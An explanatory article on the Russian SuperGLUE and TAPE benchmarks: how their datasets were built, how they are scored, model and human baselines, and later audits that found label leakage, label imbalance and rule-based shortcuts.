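# Russian SuperGLUE and TAPE: Sber's benchmarks for Russian language understanding

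## How Sber and its partners built Russian SuperGLUE

Russian SuperGLUE is a set of nine tests of how well a language model understands written Russian. Researchers at Sberbank, Russia's largest bank (now branded Sber), released it in 2020 with colleagues from HSE University, the Moscow Institute of Physics and Technology (MIPT) and Huawei. In 2022 Sber's researchers and their partners added TAPE, short for Text Attack and Perturbation Evaluation, which uses six Russian datasets to test models given few or no worked examples.

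Russian SuperGLUE and TAPE are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks, data and scoring rules for comparing models. A benchmark often comes with a leaderboard, a public ranking by score. The organisers keep the test answers private, which makes it harder to cheat or to fit a model to the test by accident. Developers run their models on the test questions and upload the predictions to get a score.

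In 2020, a typical model needed training on a task before it could take such a test. Its developer started with a pretrained model, which had already learned general patterns from a large body of text, and then fine-tuned it by training it further on solved examples of the task. Most benchmark tasks of the period therefore have three parts: training examples, validation examples for checking progress, and the test itself.

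### From GLUE to a Russian test

Russian SuperGLUE followed a pattern set by two English benchmarks. *GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018) gathered nine existing datasets, scored every submission on one website and averaged the results into a single number. By July 2019 the best GLUE score was 88.4, already above the 87.1 of non-expert humans, so largely the same team built a harder benchmark, *SuperGLUE* (Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2019). They asked the field for task proposals and received about 30. They rejected tasks that were too easy for a system based on BERT, a language model Google had released in 2018, and tasks that people could not do without long training. On the eight tasks that remained, their best system scored 71.5, compared with 89.8 for humans.

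French and Chinese already had GLUE-style suites, but Russian was covered only by two multilingual collections, XGLUE with four Russian datasets and XTREME with five. In *RussianSuperGLUE*, Shavrina, Fenogenova and colleagues (2020) considered those tasks much simpler than SuperGLUE's. They also objected that both collections test whether skills learned in one language transfer to another, which is of little use for comparing Russian-only models. They planned to rebuild the SuperGLUE task set in Russian as closely as the available data allowed.

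### Who did the work

Shavrina and colleagues presented the benchmark at EMNLP, a major language-processing conference, in November 2020. Eight of the paper's ten authors listed Sberbank as an affiliation. Tatiana Shavrina, Vladislav Mikhailov and Maria Tikhonova also listed HSE, and Anton Emelyanov also listed MIPT. Alena Fenogenova, Denis Shevelev, Andrey Chertok and Andrey Evlampiev listed only Sberbank. The other two were Ekaterina Artemova, who listed only HSE, and Valentin Malykh, who listed only Huawei's Noah's Ark lab in Moscow.

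The paper does not list each author's contribution, but other publications give some of this information. In his later thesis on benchmarking language models, *Эталонное тестирование языковых моделей на задачах понимания естественного языка*, Mikhailov states that he created the RuCoS dataset and that he alone devised its collection and human evaluation. In *Read and Reason with MuSeRC and RuCoS* (2020), Fenogenova, Mikhailov and Shevelev describe the two reading-comprehension datasets and thank Evlampiev for help with annotation. Fenogenova and Shevelev therefore probably created MuSeRC.

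DaNetQA, by contrast, came from four HSE researchers and two from Sberbank, working in an HSE laboratory for computational pragmatics (Glushkova, Machnev et al., 2020). The paper's joint first authors, Taisia Glushkova and Alexey Machnev, are not among Russian SuperGLUE's ten authors.

The benchmark paper's only funding note covers Artemova, whose work was supported by HSE's basic research programme and the state's "5-100" university excellence project. The DaNetQA paper credits the same two sources. Neither note identifies who paid the translators, editors and crowd workers for the rest of the suite. The author list suggests that Sberbank did, but this is a guess.

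### The nine tasks

The sizes below are those of version 1.0, as the 2020 paper gives them.

| Task | What the model must decide | Train / validation / test | Origin of the data | Metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiDiRus | Does one sentence follow from another? | 0 / 0 / 1,104 | Translation of the English diagnostic set | Matthews correlation |
| RCB | Does a passage support a statement, contradict it, or neither? | 438 / 220 / 348 | New, from a web corpus | F1 and accuracy |
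| PARus | Which of two sentences is the likelier cause or effect of a third? | 500 / 100 / 400 | Translation of the English COPA | Accuracy |
| MuSeRC | Which candidate answers about a paragraph are correct? | 500 / 100 / 322 paragraphs | New, from five kinds of text | F1 and exact match |
| TERRa | Does a statement follow from a short text? | 2,616 / 307 / 3,198 | New, from a web corpus | Accuracy |
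| RUSSE | Does a word have the same sense in two sentences? | 19,845 / 8,508 / 12,151 | Conversion of an older Russian dataset | Accuracy |
| RWSD | Does this pronoun refer to that noun? | 606 / 204 / 154 | Translation of the Winograd Schema Challenge | Accuracy |
| DaNetQA | Is the answer yes or no, given a Wikipedia paragraph? | 392 / 295 / 295 | New, from crowd workers | Accuracy |
| RuCoS | Which name fills the gap in a sentence about a news story? | 72,193 / 4,370 / 4,147 | New, from two news sites | F1 and exact match |

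The training and test sizes in the PARus row appear to have been swapped by mistake. Shavrina and colleagues say that PARus keeps the English split of 400 training and 500 test items, and the *Russian SuperGLUE* page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing datasets and models, lists the same sizes.

Five of Russian SuperGLUE's nine tasks were developed from scratch for Russian, although the paper's abstract describes the whole benchmark that way. Of the other four, LiDiRus, PARus and RWSD are translations, and RUSSE adapts a dataset from 2015.

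LiDiRus needed the most careful translation. The English original consists of sentence pairs that experts edited to isolate one linguistic phenomenon at a time, such as double negation or the scope of "all", and a loose translation could easily lose the phenomenon. The team hired professional translators and linguists to preserve it. Professional editors also reviewed PARus. One PARus item, translated back into English, is "The party guests were hiding behind the sofa. Why did this happen?" The choices are "It was a surprise party" and "It was a birthday". The first is correct, but matching words isn't enough to identify it because both choices fit a party.

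For TERRa and RCB, the team took text from Taiga, a large corpus of Russian web text. For TERRa, they selected sentences from news and fiction that contained a verb of thinking or speaking with a subordinate clause, and dropped sentences with rare words. People then corrected the pairs by hand. RCB uses passages whose last sentence embeds a claim under a question, a negation, a modal or an "if", so the reader must work out whether the writer is asserting it. Three of the authors did the final labelling.

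MuSeRC was harder to collect. Every question had to draw on more than one sentence of a paragraph, and Fenogenova and colleagues asked workers on Toloka, a crowdsourcing platform run by the Russian company Yandex, to write them. About 70% of the first batch was irrelevant, because most workers had cheated or written questions that could be answered from a single sentence. The team then rewrote the instructions with examples, dropped a training exercise that had only confused people, wrote a script to filter out bad submissions and had workers check the rest. They ended up with 5,236 questions and 21,798 candidate answers across 922 paragraphs.

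RuCoS, by contrast, was generated mostly by software. A program took the opening paragraphs of a news article as the passage, found a later sentence that mentioned a name from the passage, and blanked out the name. Mikhailov and his co-authors then ran two existing question-answering models on the items and discarded those the models got right. Crowd workers checked only the validation and test items. One of the two models was a version of RuBERT, which is also a baseline for the benchmark, so the filtering may partly explain RuBERT's poor score on RuCoS.

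DaNetQA copies the method of BoolQ, the English yes/no dataset, except that BoolQ's authors could draw on real Google searches. Glushkova and colleagues had to manufacture the questions:

1. Toloka workers wrote yes/no questions, starting from a list of more than 50 suggested openings.
2. A program sent each question to Google's search interface and kept it only if three Wikipedia pages came back.
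3. A BERT-based model, trained to find answers in text, picked out relevant paragraphs from those pages.
4. Other workers read each question with its paragraph and marked it "yes", "no" or unanswerable. Several people labelled every pair, and hidden control questions caught careless ones.
5. The majority label won, and the authors settled the cases that had no majority.

A question in DaNetQA can appear with several different paragraphs and have contradictory answers, because the label depends on what the paragraph implies. The builders allowed this on purpose to make the task harder. DaNetQA was one of four datasets that the team enlarged or repaired for *Russian SuperGLUE 1.1* (2022).

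### How the scoring works

Accuracy is the share of answers a model gets right. It overstates a model's ability when one answer is much more common than the others, because a model can score well by always giving that answer.

F1 combines precision, the share of the model's "yes" answers that are correct, and recall, the share of the true "yes" cases that the model finds. The formula is F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), so a model that does badly on either gets a low F1. For RuCoS, F1 measures the overlap between the name the model gives and the closest accepted answer. Exact match is stricter. On MuSeRC, the model gets credit for a question only if it judges every candidate answer correctly, and on RuCoS, its answer must match an accepted answer exactly.

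Matthews correlation compares correct and incorrect calls in both directions. With TP and TN for true positives and negatives, and FP and FN for false ones, it is

(TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

The Matthews correlation runs from −1 to 1, and uninformed guessing gets 0. Such guessing can score much higher on accuracy. In the English SuperGLUE results, a baseline that always gives the most common answer gets 62.3% accuracy on BoolQ but a correlation of 0 on the diagnostic set.

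Russian SuperGLUE turns all this into one number in two steps. Where a task has two metrics, the organisers average them, and then they average the nine task scores with equal weight. RuBERT, a BERT model that the DeepPavlov project had adapted to Russian with news and Wikipedia text, scored 0.432 and 0.468 on RCB, which makes 0.450. Its 0.656 and 0.256 on MuSeRC make 0.456, and its 0.255 and 0.251 on RuCoS make 0.253. The full set of version 1.0 results, with the pairs already averaged, looks like this:

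| Task | RuBERT | Multilingual BERT | Word-frequency baseline | Humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiDiRus | 0.186 | 0.157 | 0.059 | 0.626 |
| RCB | 0.450 | 0.406 | 0.450 | 0.691 |
| PARus | 0.610 | 0.588 | 0.480 | 0.982 |
| MuSeRC | 0.456 | 0.440 | 0.417 | 0.613 |
| TERRa | 0.639 | 0.620 | 0.470 | 0.920 |
| RUSSE | 0.894 | 0.840 | 0.660 | 0.747 |
| RWSD | 0.675 | 0.675 | 0.660 | 0.840 |
| DaNetQA | 0.749 | 0.790 | 0.680 | 0.879 |
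| RuCoS | 0.253 | 0.369 | 0.254 | 0.927 |
| Published average | 0.546 | 0.542 | 0.461 | 0.802 |

RuBERT's nine scores add up to 4.912, and a ninth of that is 0.546. (The other columns come out within about 0.002 of the published averages.)

LiDiRus, in the first row, is scored on a scale where guessing gets 0, while guessing on a two-way accuracy task gets about 0.5. The Russian SuperGLUE average combines these scores without adjusting for the difference. Wang and colleagues report the English diagnostic beside the overall SuperGLUE score but leave it out of the average, and the earlier GLUE paper offered the same set as a tool for error analysis rather than as a benchmark. Shavrina and colleagues cite SuperGLUE as the model for their scoring but give no reason for including the diagnostic in the average.

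The LiDiRus diagnostic set is only one of nine rows, but it accounts for RuBERT's entire lead over multilingual BERT. Without it, both models score 0.591. Mikhailov himself later questioned plain averages across unlike tasks in his thesis, arguing that a system can lead overall by beating the others only on outlier tasks.

### First results and the human baseline

The two main contenders in 2020 were multilingual BERT, which had learned from text in 104 languages, and RuBERT, which started from multilingual BERT's weights. A word-frequency baseline, TF-IDF, served to show how well a method could do without any understanding. It scores words by how distinctive they are and feeds those scores to a simple classifier. Even so, it tied with RuBERT on RCB and RuCoS and came within 0.015 of both BERT models on RWSD.

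The ranking of the two BERT models was not very stable either. In the benchmark paper, RuBERT lost to multilingual BERT on RuCoS, with an F1 score of 25.5 to 37.1. Later in 2020, Fenogenova and colleagues reported new runs on the reading tasks, with larger RuCoS validation and test sets, and RuBERT beat multilingual BERT on RuCoS by 34.4 to 30.6.

The team used Toloka again for the human baseline. Workers read instructions and passed a short training stage, then answered the same test questions as the models. They covered the full test sets except for RUSSE and RuCoS, where the team drew random samples of 5,000 and 1,000 items. Three to five people answered each item, and the team used the majority answer. It excluded workers who failed the training or did badly on hidden control questions.

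The human score of 0.802 comes from a vote among paid, lightly trained annotators, so it is a reference point rather than an upper limit. The annotators agreed moderately on the reading tasks. Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, averaged 0.55 on MuSeRC and 0.48 on RuCoS. On LiDiRus, the Russian annotators scored only 0.626, compared with 0.77 for annotators of the English original. On RUSSE, RuBERT beat the humans by 15 points when the benchmark came out. Shavrina and colleagues concluded that the models had solved the task, though a gap that size could equally have come from a problem with the labels or the annotators' instructions.

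### One model, two languages

Because LiDiRus is a translation, it was the only part of the suite that allowed researchers to compare the same model on the same sentence pairs in English and Russian. Shavrina and colleagues trained multilingual BERT on textual entailment in each language and then tested it on the matching diagnostic. The correlation was about 0.20 in English and 0.15 in Russian.

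They suggested that the model is simply better at English, but were more interested in how results varied by linguistic phenomenon. The categories where the model did worse in Russian than in English were mostly syntactic, such as ellipsis, datives and prepositional phrases. It did better in Russian on some semantic categories, including factivity (whether "he knew that" implies that it was so). They inferred that BERT's design settings may suit English syntax and may not carry over to every language. They also conceded that the diagnostic's categories, at least the syntactic ones, centre on English.

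A gap of 0.05 is weak evidence for this. With 1,104 pairs, the sampling error on a correlation of this size is roughly 0.03, and each phenomenon accounts for only a fraction of the pairs. Differences between the English and Russian training examples could also produce such a gap.

The Russian SuperGLUE paper also compares multilingual BERT's overall scores, which were 60.8 on the English suite and 54.2 on the Russian one. It notes that the English suite includes Winogender, a gender-bias test on which the best models score above 90. But under the published English rules, neither Winogender nor the diagnostic counts towards the average. If the 60.8 follows those rules, the comparable Russian score, without the diagnostic, is 59.1, and the gap between the languages narrows from 6.6 points to 1.7.

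## What audits of the test data found

In 2021 the developers of Russian SuperGLUE published an audit of their own benchmark and a repaired version, 1.1. They listed three weaknesses in version 1.0: test answers may have leaked, some test sets had unbalanced answers, and the two reading datasets were small and contained typos and inconsistencies. *Russian SuperGLUE 1.1* reports that they changed four datasets and wrote entirely new test sets for two of them, RUSSE and DaNetQA. They then re-ran the baselines, asked other participants to resubmit and stopped supporting the old version.

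### The builders' own repairs

On RUSSE, the word-sense task, RuBERT already scored 15 points higher than the human annotators in 2020. mBART, a multilingual translation model, later scored almost 99%, compared with about 75% for humans. The builders had made the task by converting a dataset whose test portion was public, and they thought this might have leaked the answers, though they did not trace how any model had obtained them. A majority vote of Russian speakers disagrees with a quarter of the labels, so a model could hardly match 99% of them through understanding alone. mBART probably learned the labels themselves, either from the public data or from patterns that the training and test examples shared.

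For the new test set, the team dropped rare and outdated target words, collected sentences from 2020 articles on Wikinews and the news site Lenta.ru, and checked the word senses by hand. This produced 18,892 pairs. Humans scored 80.5% on them, and the best model, a conversational version of RuBERT, scored 72.9%.

In DaNetQA, about 80% of the answers were "yes". A program that always answered "yes" would have scored about 0.80, ahead of RuBERT at 0.749 and roughly level with multilingual BERT at 0.790. The team collected more questions by the original method and converted part of MuSeRC into yes/no questions, which crowd workers labelled. The dataset grew from 982 items to 3,375. The team checked the validation and test sets by hand and balanced them so that half the answers are "yes".

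The repairs to the reading tasks were smaller. For RuCoS, the team nearly doubled the validation and test sets, to more than 7,000 items each, and corrected the crowd workers' annotations. For MuSeRC, it corrected mistakes in the texts and reported adding more than 300 training samples, but both versions list the same sizes of 500 training, 100 validation and 322 test paragraphs.

The table gives the scores before and after the repairs, with paired metrics averaged.

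| Task | RuBERT | Multilingual BERT | Word-frequency baseline | Humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RUSSE | 0.894 → 0.726 | 0.840 → 0.690 | 0.660 → 0.570 | 0.747 → 0.805 |
| DaNetQA | 0.749 → 0.639 | 0.790 → 0.624 | 0.680 → 0.621 | 0.879 → 0.915 |
| MuSeRC | 0.456 → 0.518 | 0.440 → 0.439 | 0.417 → 0.415 | 0.613 → 0.613 |
| RuCoS | 0.253 → 0.317 | 0.369 → 0.290 | 0.254 → 0.256 | 0.927 → 0.910 |
| All nine tasks | 0.546 → 0.521 | 0.542 → 0.495 | 0.461 → 0.434 | 0.802 → 0.811 |

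RuBERT's new score on DaNetQA is lower than its old one, but it is better evidence of ability. Always giving the same answer now earns 0.503, and RuBERT scores 14 points above that. Its old score was about five points below what the same strategy earned at the time.

The drop on RUSSE is harder to interpret. Even the word-frequency baseline lost nine points, and the new test set uses recent news while the training examples stayed the same, so unfamiliar text may explain part of the drop. Some of the score changes are also noise from retraining. RuBERT's score on PARus went from 0.610 to 0.574, although the team did not change that dataset.

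### Scoring with hand-written rules

Version 1.1 soon underwent a second audit. In *Unreasonable Effectiveness of Rule-Based Heuristics in Solving Russian SuperGLUE Tasks* (2021), Tatyana Iazykova, Denis Kapelyushnik and Olga Bystrova of HSE and Andrey Kutuzov of the University of Oslo asked how high a score they could get without any machine learning. None of them had written the benchmark paper, but Bystrova also listed Sberbank as an affiliation, so the audit was not fully independent of the bank.

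Researchers searched the training data for shallow heuristics, simple rules that predict an answer without any understanding of the text. They checked each rule on the validation data and combined the useful ones into a chain of if-else statements. Where no rule applied, the program gave the most common answer or a random one. They then submitted the predictions to the leaderboard like any other participant.

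These are four of the rules. The last column gives the baseline for each rule, which is the share of all validation items that have the answer the rule predicts. For TERRa, the baseline is calculated from the training and validation items together.

| Task | Rule | Items covered | Correct when used | Share with that answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSeRC | An answer that has no words in common with the paragraph is wrong | 9.9% | 89.1% | 55.6% |
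| RCB | If the statement has five to seven words, the passage neither supports nor contradicts it | 34% | 70% | 52.7% |
| DaNetQA | If the question has more than five words, the answer is "no" | 46% | 71% | 49.8% |
| TERRa | If the text has more than 32 words, the statement follows from it | 45% | 60% | about 51% |

The MuSeRC rule is a sensible reading strategy, but the other three only count words. They work because of how people wrote or selected the items, since nothing about Russian makes longer questions more likely to have the answer "no".

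Every DaNetQA question in the validation set that opens with "входит ли" ("does it belong to") has the answer "no". The stated coverage of 37% for a rule based on this pattern is doubtful, because the five DaNetQA rules based on how a question opens have a combined coverage of 115%. The total can't exceed 100%, since a question can only open one way.

The rules scored 0.468 overall, the same as RuGPT3-Medium, one of Sber's language models. RuGPT3-Small scored 0.438, multilingual BERT 0.495 and RuBERT 0.521. The leader in May 2021 was Golden Transformer, an ensemble of models, with 0.679.

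| Task | Most common answer | Rules | RuBERT | Golden Transformer | Humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiDiRus | 0.000 | 0.147 | 0.191 | 0.000 | 0.626 |
| RCB | 0.351 | 0.419 | 0.415 | 0.476 | 0.691 |
| PARus | 0.498 | 0.478 | 0.574 | 0.908 | 0.982 |
| MuSeRC | 0.000 | 0.454 | 0.518 | 0.880 | 0.613 |
| TERRa | 0.513 | 0.549 | 0.642 | 0.871 | 0.920 |
| RUSSE | 0.587 | 0.595 | 0.726 | 0.587 | 0.805 |
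| RWSD | 0.669 | 0.669 | 0.669 | 0.545 | 0.840 |
| DaNetQA | 0.503 | 0.642 | 0.639 | 0.917 | 0.915 |
| RuCoS | 0.249 | 0.259 | 0.317 | 0.922 | 0.910 |
| Average | 0.374 | 0.468 | 0.521 | 0.679 | 0.811 |

The rules helped most on MuSeRC, followed by LiDiRus and DaNetQA. MuSeRC accounts for more than half of their overall lead over always giving the most common answer. That baseline scores zero on MuSeRC because it marks every answer "wrong" and so never finds a correct one. Random guessing scores about 0.28 there, so the real gain is smaller than it looks. On RUSSE and TERRa, the rules scored only 1 to 4 points higher than a constant answer.

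Golden Transformer scored zero on LiDiRus and 0.587 on RUSSE, exactly what a model gets by giving the same answer every time. Its developers may have submitted placeholder answers for those two tasks.

### The constant answer on RWSD

For RWSD, the pronoun task, Iazykova and colleagues found no rule that did better than always giving the most common answer, which was enough to tie for first place.

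The RWSD test has 154 items, and the correct answer is "false" for 103 of them, so answering "false" every time scores 103/154 = 0.669. On the version 1.1 leaderboard, six of the nine neural systems scored exactly 0.669: mT5 Large, both RuBERT models, multilingual BERT, RuGPT3-Medium and RuGPT3-Small. The other three scored lower. The six almost certainly answered "false" to every item, because models that were resolving pronouns would be very unlikely to all get exactly 103 items right.

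The leaderboard does not show whether the models learned to do this or their developers did it. The same score was even more common by 2023. *A Family of Pretrained Transformer Language Models for Russian* (Zmitrovich, Abramov et al., 2023) compares 22 models, mostly Sber's own, and 21 of them scored 66.9% on RWSD. The best model, FRED-T5-XL, scored 0.752 overall, and about 0.074 of that came from RWSD.

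Iazykova and colleagues also estimated how much unevenly split labels inflate scores across the six tasks that use accuracy. Five tasks have two possible labels and RCB has three, so a guesser would average (5 × 1/2 + 1/3) / 6 = 0.472 if the labels were evenly split. They put the average for the actual labels at 0.538 and described the difference as a form of data leakage, because a model can copy the training set's label proportions.

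The paper doesn't show how it calculated 0.538, which looks too high for random guessing. In its own results, guessing in proportion to the training labels averages 0.497 on the six tasks, while always giving the most common answer averages 0.542, so the 0.538 figure seems to describe a constant answer. RWSD also fits the paper's explanation poorly. "False" makes up 51% of the RWSD training set and 67% of the test set, so copying the training proportions would gain almost nothing there.

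### Do the models use the same rules?

Iazykova and colleagues argued that the language models probably got much of their score from cues like these, though they conceded that they had no direct proof. They cited earlier studies of English, which had found that BERT relied on shallow cues. They also argued that this explanation was simpler, because a large network is very good at finding regularities and there is less need to assume that it understands Russian.

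Equal scores are weak evidence that the models rely on these rules, because two systems can each get 64% on DaNetQA while being right about different questions. The audit did not compare the rules' answers with the models' answers item by item, but the researchers suggested this as a next step. They also called for a Russian version of HANS, an English test set on which the usual shallow rules give wrong answers, so a model that relies on them should do badly.

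The rules also scored far below the best system, Golden Transformer, on three tasks. On PARus they performed at chance, while Golden Transformer scored 0.908. On MuSeRC they got every candidate answer right for 24% of questions, while Golden Transformer did so for 82%. On RuCoS they scored 0.26 against its 0.92. The critics accepted that large models seem to learn something real about Russian on these tasks.

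That concession applies more to the best system than to most of the others. On RuCoS, three RuGPT3 models scored between 0.21 and 0.23, below the rules, and on PARus multilingual BERT scored only 0.528. The benchmark's builders attributed the jump in scores at the top of the leaderboard to ensembling, automatic translation and a classifier that weighted the models for each task. If the ensemble translated the questions into English, its score may partly reflect an understanding of English rather than Russian.

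These specific rules are a poor explanation for the scores of later, stronger models. In the 2023 comparison by Zmitrovich and colleagues, FRED-T5-XL scored 86.9% on TERRa and 88.2% on DaNetQA, at least 24 points above the rules on each. It also reached a correlation of 0.465 on LiDiRus, which has no training examples of its own to learn cues from. A model could still be using subtler cues than the ones four people found by hand. For the weaker models of 2021, it is impossible to tell from the scores alone whether they had a little understanding or relied on a few effective shortcuts.

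### What the maintainers changed

The critics recommended that the maintainers even out the test labels, remove the most obvious cues, and publish official baselines for the most common answer and for weighted random guessing.

The maintainers had already balanced DaNetQA, but they left RWSD as it was, and giving the same answer every time still scored 0.669 on it in 2023. The critics had also sent them a large collection of annotation errors and doubtful items, but there is no published record of a further revision that used it. Weighted random guessing and the rules did appear on the leaderboard, but under the team name "ling_ling". The results match the critics' own scores, so they were evidently the critics' submissions rather than official baselines.

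Fenogenova, Chervyakov and colleagues (2024), a team that included several of the same builders, followed some of the advice in a successor benchmark, *MERA*. They included an official random baseline and enlarged the RWSD test to 260 items, on which the models they tried scored close to 50%.

### Doubts about the human baseline

On MuSeRC, humans judged every candidate answer correctly for only 42% of the questions, compared with 81.9% for the Golden Transformer ensemble. This gap may not mean that the ensemble understands Russian paragraphs better than people do.

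Part of this comes from the exact-match metric, which turns a moderate error rate into a low score. MuSeRC has about four candidate answers per question, and a single mistake makes the whole question count as wrong. Someone who judges each candidate correctly 81% of the time, independently, would get all four right about 43% of the time. The human F1 score of 0.806 is consistent with this.

An error rate of one in five is still high for native speakers. The workers had only a short training stage, whereas the models learned from thousands of labelled answers and could pick up the annotators' habits, such as how complete an answer has to be to count as correct. Better reading and better knowledge of the labelling conventions would both raise a model's score, so a higher score doesn't show which one improved. The same problem is milder in the English original, where humans average 66.9 on the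 multi-sentence reading task and DeBERTa, the 2021 leader, averages 76.0.

Human scores also depend on the test version. On RUSSE, humans scored 74.7% on the old test and 80.5% on the new one under the same annotation procedure. For RuCoS, the team did not repeat the human test and stated that the results remained the same, but the published exact-match score fell from 0.924 to 0.89. Golden Transformer's score of 0.924 matches the earlier human score and exceeds the later one.

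Fenogenova and colleagues measured human accuracy on RCB again for MERA and got 61.0%, down from 70.2%. The two scores are not directly comparable because the tests, though both have 438 items, have different label distributions. The most common answer covers 48.4% of the older test. In MERA, several models score exactly 33.3%, with the F1 they would get by giving the same answer to every item in a test with three equal classes. The nine-point drop may therefore come from the new mix of items rather than from less careful annotators.

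### The objection to a single average

In *How not to Lie with a Benchmark* (2021), Shavrina and Malykh, two of Russian SuperGLUE's builders, criticised its use of a plain average to combine scores. They argued that a plain average treats tasks of different difficulty and size alike and hides how uneven a system's results are. They recalculated four leaderboards with the geometric mean, which multiplies *n* scores and takes the *n*-th root, and with the harmonic mean, which divides *n* by the sum of the scores' reciprocals. A very low score reduces both of these means more than it reduces a plain average. With either mean, humans moved from 16th to first on GLUE and from third to first on SuperGLUE.

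Shavrina and Malykh did not recalculate Russian SuperGLUE, and these means would work badly there. Golden Transformer's zero on LiDiRus would make its geometric mean zero and move the top system to last place. Neither mean makes sense for RuGPT3-Small, which has a negative score on LiDiRus. Shavrina and Malykh noted this general problem with Matthews correlation.

Another way to avoid the problem is to use only the order of the scores, not their size. In *Vote'n'Rank*, Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues (2022) treat each task as a voter that ranks the systems, then combine the rankings with one of eight voting rules. Under the Borda rule, for example, the last system on a task gets no points, the next one up gets one, and so on. The Copeland rule compares systems in pairs, and one system beats another if it ranks higher on more tasks.

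Three of Russian SuperGLUE's builders, Mikhailov, Shavrina and Artemova, worked on the study by Rofin and colleagues, but its case studies cover GLUE, SuperGLUE and VALUE, a video-and-language benchmark, and not the Russian leaderboard. Humans rose by up to 13 places on GLUE under some of the ranking rules, and ranked first on SuperGLUE under three of them.

Under the pairwise method, a few hand-written if-else rules rank above the language model RuGPT3-Medium on the Russian tasks. Both average 0.468, but the rules win on five tasks, lose on three and tie on RWSD.

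Several of the voting methods produce many ties, and a new entry can change the order of two existing systems. When Rofin and colleagues built up the SuperGLUE leaderboard one system at a time, the order of the first two changed about five times on average under Borda and never under the arithmetic mean. Voting also ignores the size of a lead, so a win by 0.001 counts as much as a win by 0.5.

MERA kept the plain average as its overall score, although Fenogenova and colleagues acknowledged the "considerable criticism" of such totals, citing *Vote'n'Rank*. They left the diagnostic tasks out of that score.

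## What the TAPE experiments measured

By 2021 the best system on the Russian SuperGLUE leaderboard had passed the human baseline on DaNetQA, MuSeRC and RuCoS. Taktasheva, Shavrina and colleagues (2022) cited those three tasks in *TAPE* to explain why Russian needed harder questions. They also wanted to test models without fine-tuning, as developers had begun to use them, with a prompt that described the task and gave no worked examples (zero-shot) or only a handful (few-shot). The team knew of only one few-shot benchmark in a language other than English, the Chinese FewCLUE.

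The TAPE paper has 14 authors, and the first three, Ekaterina Taktasheva, Tatiana Shavrina and Alena Fenogenova, contributed equally. Eight of the 14 listed SberDevices, a Sber company. Of these, Taktasheva and Maria Tikhonova also listed HSE, and Shavrina also listed AIRI, the Artificial Intelligence Research Institute. Five others listed only HSE. Ekaterina Artemova had moved to LMU Munich and Huawei's Noah's Ark lab. Six of the 14 had also written the Russian SuperGLUE paper, and TAPE was a response to that benchmark's limits.

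### The six datasets

| Dataset | What the model must do | Origin | Training pool | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winograd | Decide whether a pronoun refers to a given noun | Sentences from the Russian National Corpus | 804 | 976 or 986 |
| RuOpenBookQA | Pick one of four answers to a school science question | Machine translation of the English OpenBookQA | 2,339 | 500 |
| RuWorldTree | Pick one of four answers to a school science question | Translation of the English WorldTree | 118 | 629 |
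| MultiQ | Answer a question by combining two paragraphs | Wikidata and Wikipedia | 1,056 | 1,000 |
| CheGeKa | Answer a quiz question in free text | An existing Russian quiz dataset | 29,376 | 520 |
| Ethics | Answer five yes/no questions about a situation | News and fiction from the Taiga corpus | 254 and 259 | 1,000 and 1,000 |

(The paper gives both figures for the Winograd test and doesn't explain the difference.)

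For Winograd, the team listed 11 grammatical constructions that leave a reference ambiguous and searched the corpus for them. One result was "a brooch from Pompeii that has survived the centuries", where the Russian word for "that" could grammatically refer to the brooch or the city. A parser proposed the correct reading, and the team checked it. The two science sets needed less work because the team mostly checked translations. CheGeKa's questions come from fans of the television quiz "What? Where? When?" and depend on wit as well as knowledge. In the category "Commedia dell'arte", for example, the clue is that "he" wrote the music for *Turandot*, and the answer is Puccini.

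MultiQ was the most elaborate to build. Wikidata stores facts as triplets of a subject, a relation and an object. A program looked for two triplets that share a link, such as "Johannes Block, country of citizenship, Germany" and "Germany, continent, Europe". ruT5-large, a Russian text-generation model fine-tuned on several hundred handwritten question templates, turned these chains into questions. The example became a question about which continent Johannes Block's country of citizenship is in. Another model paraphrased the questions to make them more varied, and a program attached two Wikipedia paragraphs that together mention every link in the chain.

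Toloka workers then marked the linking name in one paragraph and the answer in the other. They also flagged questions answerable from one paragraph alone. The team dropped items where the workers disagreed too much about what to mark, and checked the rest by hand.

### Examples, draws and altered copies

Taktasheva and colleagues tested each model with 0, 1, 4 and 8 worked examples in the prompt. The choice of examples can change a score, so they drew five random sets from the training pool for each few-shot setting and reported the average score and standard deviation. They also added copies of each test with typing errors and other alterations, and broke results down by subgroups such as question length and school grade.

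The main text gives training sets of only 47 to 64 examples, while the appendix gives the larger pools in the table above. The smaller figures are probably counts of the distinct examples the program drew, since five draws each of 1, 4 and 8 examples make 5 × (1 + 4 + 8) = 65.

For tasks with fixed options, the models did not write an answer. A program inserted each option into the prompt and calculated the perplexity of the whole text, which measures how poorly the model predicts it:

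PPL(t) = exp(−(1/|t|) × Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁))

Here *t* is the text, |t| is its length in tokens (words or pieces of words), and *p* is the probability the model assigns to each token given the tokens before it. The sum runs over every token. The option with the lowest perplexity counts as the model's answer.

Dividing by the length can change which option is chosen. Suppose a question has ten tokens whose negative log-probabilities add up to 30. Option A adds one token with a negative log-probability of 2, which gives an average of 32/11 = 2.91 and a perplexity of 18.3. Option B adds three such tokens, which gives 36/13 = 2.77 and a perplexity of 15.9. B is chosen because its perplexity is lower, although the model assigns A the higher total probability. The team also tried choosing by the total, but this did worse on samples of the training data.

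MultiQ and CheGeKa have no options to compare, so there the models had to generate text.

### Scores for models and people

The team tested three of Sber's own models: RuGPT3-Small (125 million parameters, the numbers a model learns in training), RuGPT3-Medium (350 million) and RuGPT3-Large (760 million). The table shows results for the largest. Each cell gives F1 followed by accuracy, or by exact match for MultiQ and CheGeKa, all out of 100.

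| Task | Large, no examples | Large, 8 examples | Random guessing | Humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winograd | 39.2 / 55.5 | 39.2 / 57.6 | 51.7 / 51.3 | 86.6 / 87.0 |
| RuWorldTree | 40.8 / 40.7 | 41.9 / 41.9 | 26.0 / 26.1 | 83.8 / 83.7 |
| RuOpenBookQA | 39.6 / 39.6 | 38.8 / 38.9 | 21.4 / 21.6 | 87.5 / 86.5 |
| MultiQ | 0.1 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 | – | 92.8 / 91.0 |
| CheGeKa | 0.6 / 0.0 | 0.5 / 0.5 | – | 71.9 / 64.5 |
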